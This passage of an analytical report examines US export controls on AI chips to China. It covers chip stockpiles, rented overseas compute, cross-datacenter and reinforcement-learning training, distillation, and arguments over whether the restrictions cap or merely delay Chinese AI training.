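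Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). An H200 has the same peak arithmetic rate as an H100, so these chips would provide two thirds as much computing power as Huawei's output for 2026. At $30,000 each, they would be worth $18 billion, over five times Nvidia's licensed sales in the two quarters. Either Nvidia has not counted most of them as sales to China or the 600,000 figure is too high.

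**Rented chips.** Computing power rented abroad is the largest and least certain item in ChinaTalk's count. Much of it is in Southeast Asia, including a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that Oracle operates for ByteDance. A developer that rents a large enough cluster can train the whole model there, and only the data, the instructions and the finished model need to cross the border. The delay on the connection to China, which ChinaTalk cites, is therefore a weak reason to doubt that Chinese developers can use these chips for large training runs. The size of each foreign cluster and the US rule of November 2026 on remote access are more serious limits.

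### Which restrictions splitting weakens

**Limits on speed per chip** remain almost fully effective. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s, which add up to only 224,000 H100-equivalents. Cross-datacenter training makes it easier to house and power so many slow chips, since they no longer have to be in one place, but it does not increase their total computing capacity.

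**Limits on the links between chips** were weak from the start. The A800's links ran at two thirds of the A100's speed. In the 70-billion-parameter example from the start of this report, eight A100-class chips sharing each layer might sustain 150 trillion operations per second each and would need 1.43 seconds to do the arithmetic for a piece of text. Exchanging results would take another 0.13 seconds at the A100's link speed, or 0.19 seconds at the A800's. The slower links would lengthen the work by about 4 percent, even if the chips never computed while sending data.

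In China Telecom's 500 km trial, training worked over far slower links between sites. A much lower limit on the speed of links inside the server would still hinder training, because no long-distance technique avoids the traffic that tensor parallelism creates.

**Limits on the number of chips sold** to each company could be defeated by splitting a training run across companies, but a limit on the national total could not. Washington has approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, with up to 100,000 chips for each. One full allowance could perform about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, or 0.6 times the computing used for Grok 4. If all ten companies combined their chips in one run at 94 percent relative efficiency, they could do more than nine times as much as one company. Rivals would have to pool their most valuable hardware, though, and no documented Chinese run has involved that.

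Under the November rule, a foreign datacenter can rent only about 760 H200s to Chinese companies before its suppliers need a license. A developer could try to rent small clusters from many unrelated operators and join them by two-level training. Matching a single cluster of 100,000 H200s would take more than 130 such clusters, far more than the nine that Shanghai AI Laboratory combined or the 16 in its tests. Regulators might also decide to count the clusters as linked.

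**Limits on manufacturing equipment and memory** reduce the supply of new chips, and splitting a run across datacenters doesn't increase it. Mixing chips helps a little, because a developer that can't get enough of Huawei's Ascends can add other Chinese chips. But Huawei accounts for about 78 percent of Chinese-made capacity in ChinaTalk's count, so even a developer that had all of Huawei's chips would gain less than 30 percent more capacity by adding those of every other Chinese maker.

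### The case that the controls bind

Feith told the Senate that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's and that the gap could widen to 17 times by 2027. He called computing power China's main chokepoint in AI, but added in his written testimony that the US advantage "is not self-executing" and depends on policy and enforcement. At the December hearing, the committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, and its senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, both pressed for stricter control (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

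Ownership figures support Feith's view. Epoch AI estimated that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips, and that their share had been falling. Worldwide sales of AI computing power have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so Chinese supply has to grow that fast to keep its share. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom shipped TPUs, the chips it makes with Google, equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026 alone. That is more computing power than ChinaTalk found in all of China.

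According to Feith, leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have also said publicly that limited access to advanced chips is a major constraint on their plans. They may be exaggerating, because a shortage excuses a weaker model and strengthens a request for state support, but Chinese developers' choices are consistent with a shortage. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia, according to Epoch AI's report on Huawei. ByteDance and Tencent planned to run finished models on Huawei chips and save their Nvidia chips for training.

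The best reply is that a national chip shortage doesn't determine how large a single training run can be. A developer could match Grok 4's training compute with a twelfth of China's official computing capacity. A smaller run also doesn't always produce a much weaker model. LongCat-2.0 came close to the best American models of early 2026 with about a fiftieth of Grok 4's training compute. The reply is correct for any single run, but a developer that uses most of its chips for one model has fewer left for experiments and customers.

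### Delay or cap

Others hold that the controls raise costs and slow China down without setting a ceiling. Epoch AI argued in its July 2025 newsletter that the restrictions made training frontier models much more expensive for Chinese developers but did not prevent it. In a later report on Huawei, Epoch AI was more pessimistic about China's chances of catching up by 2030, but still described progress as harder and slower rather than blocked.

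Liu Yunjie of the CENI research network is more hopeful about what good networks can do, but they can raise only the share of computing capacity that a run can use, not the total. The broader argument that restrictions only delay larger runs is stronger, because a fixed ceiling would require Chinese chip output to stop growing. Huawei nearly doubled its number of chips in a year, and in Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030, one year's output would be several times what China has now. China will probably be able to match any particular run size eventually, including today's American record.

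But a delay is a serious disadvantage when the leaders keep advancing. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's. If China's largest training runs were also three years behind and the largest American runs kept growing fivefold a year, China's would be 125 times smaller. The restrictions may therefore hold Chinese training to a small fraction of the largest American run, even though they can't keep it below a fixed number of FLOP permanently.

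### Whether the controls speed up self-sufficiency

The opposing case is that restrictions strengthen the Chinese industry they are meant to hold back. Huang said in May 2026 that China has "all the chips they need". Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has ‘all the chips they need’* went further and argued that US policy had forced China into self-sufficiency. Huang has an obvious interest in selling to China, but the market has moved toward Chinese suppliers. Tom's Hardware reported that Chinese makers delivered 1.65 million AI chips, apparently in 2025, and that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell below 60 percent. Its share had been about 90 percent before the controls.

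Epoch AI describes a possible feedback loop. Developers who can't buy Nvidia's chips have to use Huawei's, so they find faults in Huawei's software and help fix them. The better software then attracts more developers. The TeleChat3 engineers made one such fix when they changed the power setting on their Ascend chips.

However, a growing share of a restricted market does not mean that China has enough chips. If it did, buyers would have little reason to pay smugglers, and the price of a 950PR would not have risen by a third. Much of Huawei's output has also depended on foreign parts. Of the 1.5 million chips in Epoch AI's estimate for 2026, 510,000 contain foreign HBM.

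The argument is also stronger against some restrictions than others. A ban on finished chips gives Chinese chipmakers customers, while limits on lithography machines and HBM make those customers harder to supply. Washington could keep the equipment controls but allow more chip sales, which would reduce the pressure to switch to Huawei.

Beijing might not go along with that. It has wanted its own chip industry since before the US rules, and its 2017 AI plan named hardware as a weakness. It has refused to let in most of the H200s, which suggests that it now limits imports to protect domestic chipmakers, even if that causes a shortage. If so, relaxing the US controls would increase China's computing power less than the number of licenses suggests.

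### Reinforcement learning across sites

All of these figures treat training as one large pretraining run. Developers now also improve finished models by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and learns from the results:

1. Chips generate several answers to each problem.
2. A program or another model scores the answers, for example by running the code they contain.
3. Other chips adjust the parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely.
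4. The generating chips receive the new parameters and continue.

Generating answers takes a large part of the computing time, and it is much easier to spread over distant sites than pretraining. Each site needs a copy of the model but can work on its own problems without exchanging data with the other sites. It returns only text, scores and the probability the model gave each token.

In the 70-billion-parameter example, ordinary data parallelism sends an average of 260 Gbit/s each way. A site that only generates answers receives 140 gigabytes of new parameters with each update, which averages less than 2 Gbit/s if updates come every ten minutes. If 1,000 chips at the site each generate 1,000 tokens per second and return 8 bytes per token, the site sends back only 64 Mbit/s.

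A slow or broken site also does little harm, because it delivers fewer answers while the other sites keep working. For the same reason, different sites can use different chips, although small differences in the chips' arithmetic can make the recorded probabilities slightly wrong.

Some answers come from an older version of the model by the time they arrive. The training chips can correct for this by giving each token a weight:

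weight = probability under the current model / probability when generated

If the old model gave a token a probability of 0.20 and the current one gives it 0.25, the weight is 1.25. The correction becomes unreliable when the two versions differ too much, so a site can fall only a few updates behind.

Reinforcement learning also makes better use of the chips that China has. It requires the model to generate text, which depends heavily on memory bandwidth because the chip has to read the model's parameters repeatedly. An H20 has 15 percent of an H100's arithmetic speed but slightly more memory bandwidth, about 4 terabytes per second. China's 1.5 million H20s therefore equal about 1.8 million H100s by memory bandwidth, compared with 224,000 by arithmetic speed. Huawei's future output also compares better with Nvidia's by memory bandwidth, though to a lesser extent. If Huawei has only Chinese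 HBM, Epoch AI expects its output to reach 3.2 percent of Nvidia's in 2028 by memory bandwidth, compared with about 1 percent by arithmetic speed.

### What a cap on pretraining would still limit

Distillation also lets a developer avoid a large training run. The developer collects answers from a stronger model and trains its own model to imitate them. Training a 100-billion-parameter model on 10 billion tokens of such answers takes 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than half a percent of the nine-cluster run. Someone else has already paid to train the stronger model, and chip restrictions don't stop anyone from copying its answers. But distillation works best for catching up, because it gives little help with problems the stronger model can't solve. It also ends if the stronger model's owner cuts off access.

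Reinforcement learning also has limits, because it starts from a pretrained model. If that model almost never solves a kind of problem, there are few good answers to learn from. A larger pretraining run can therefore make the later stages more productive.

A cap on pretraining alone would thus leave a Chinese developer several ways to improve a model, which it could combine. A shortage of total computing capacity is harder to work around, because generating answers for reinforcement learning, testing new ideas and serving customers all compete for the same chips. As more of the work becomes easy to spread over many sites, the number of chips a developer can use matters more relative to the size of its largest cluster.
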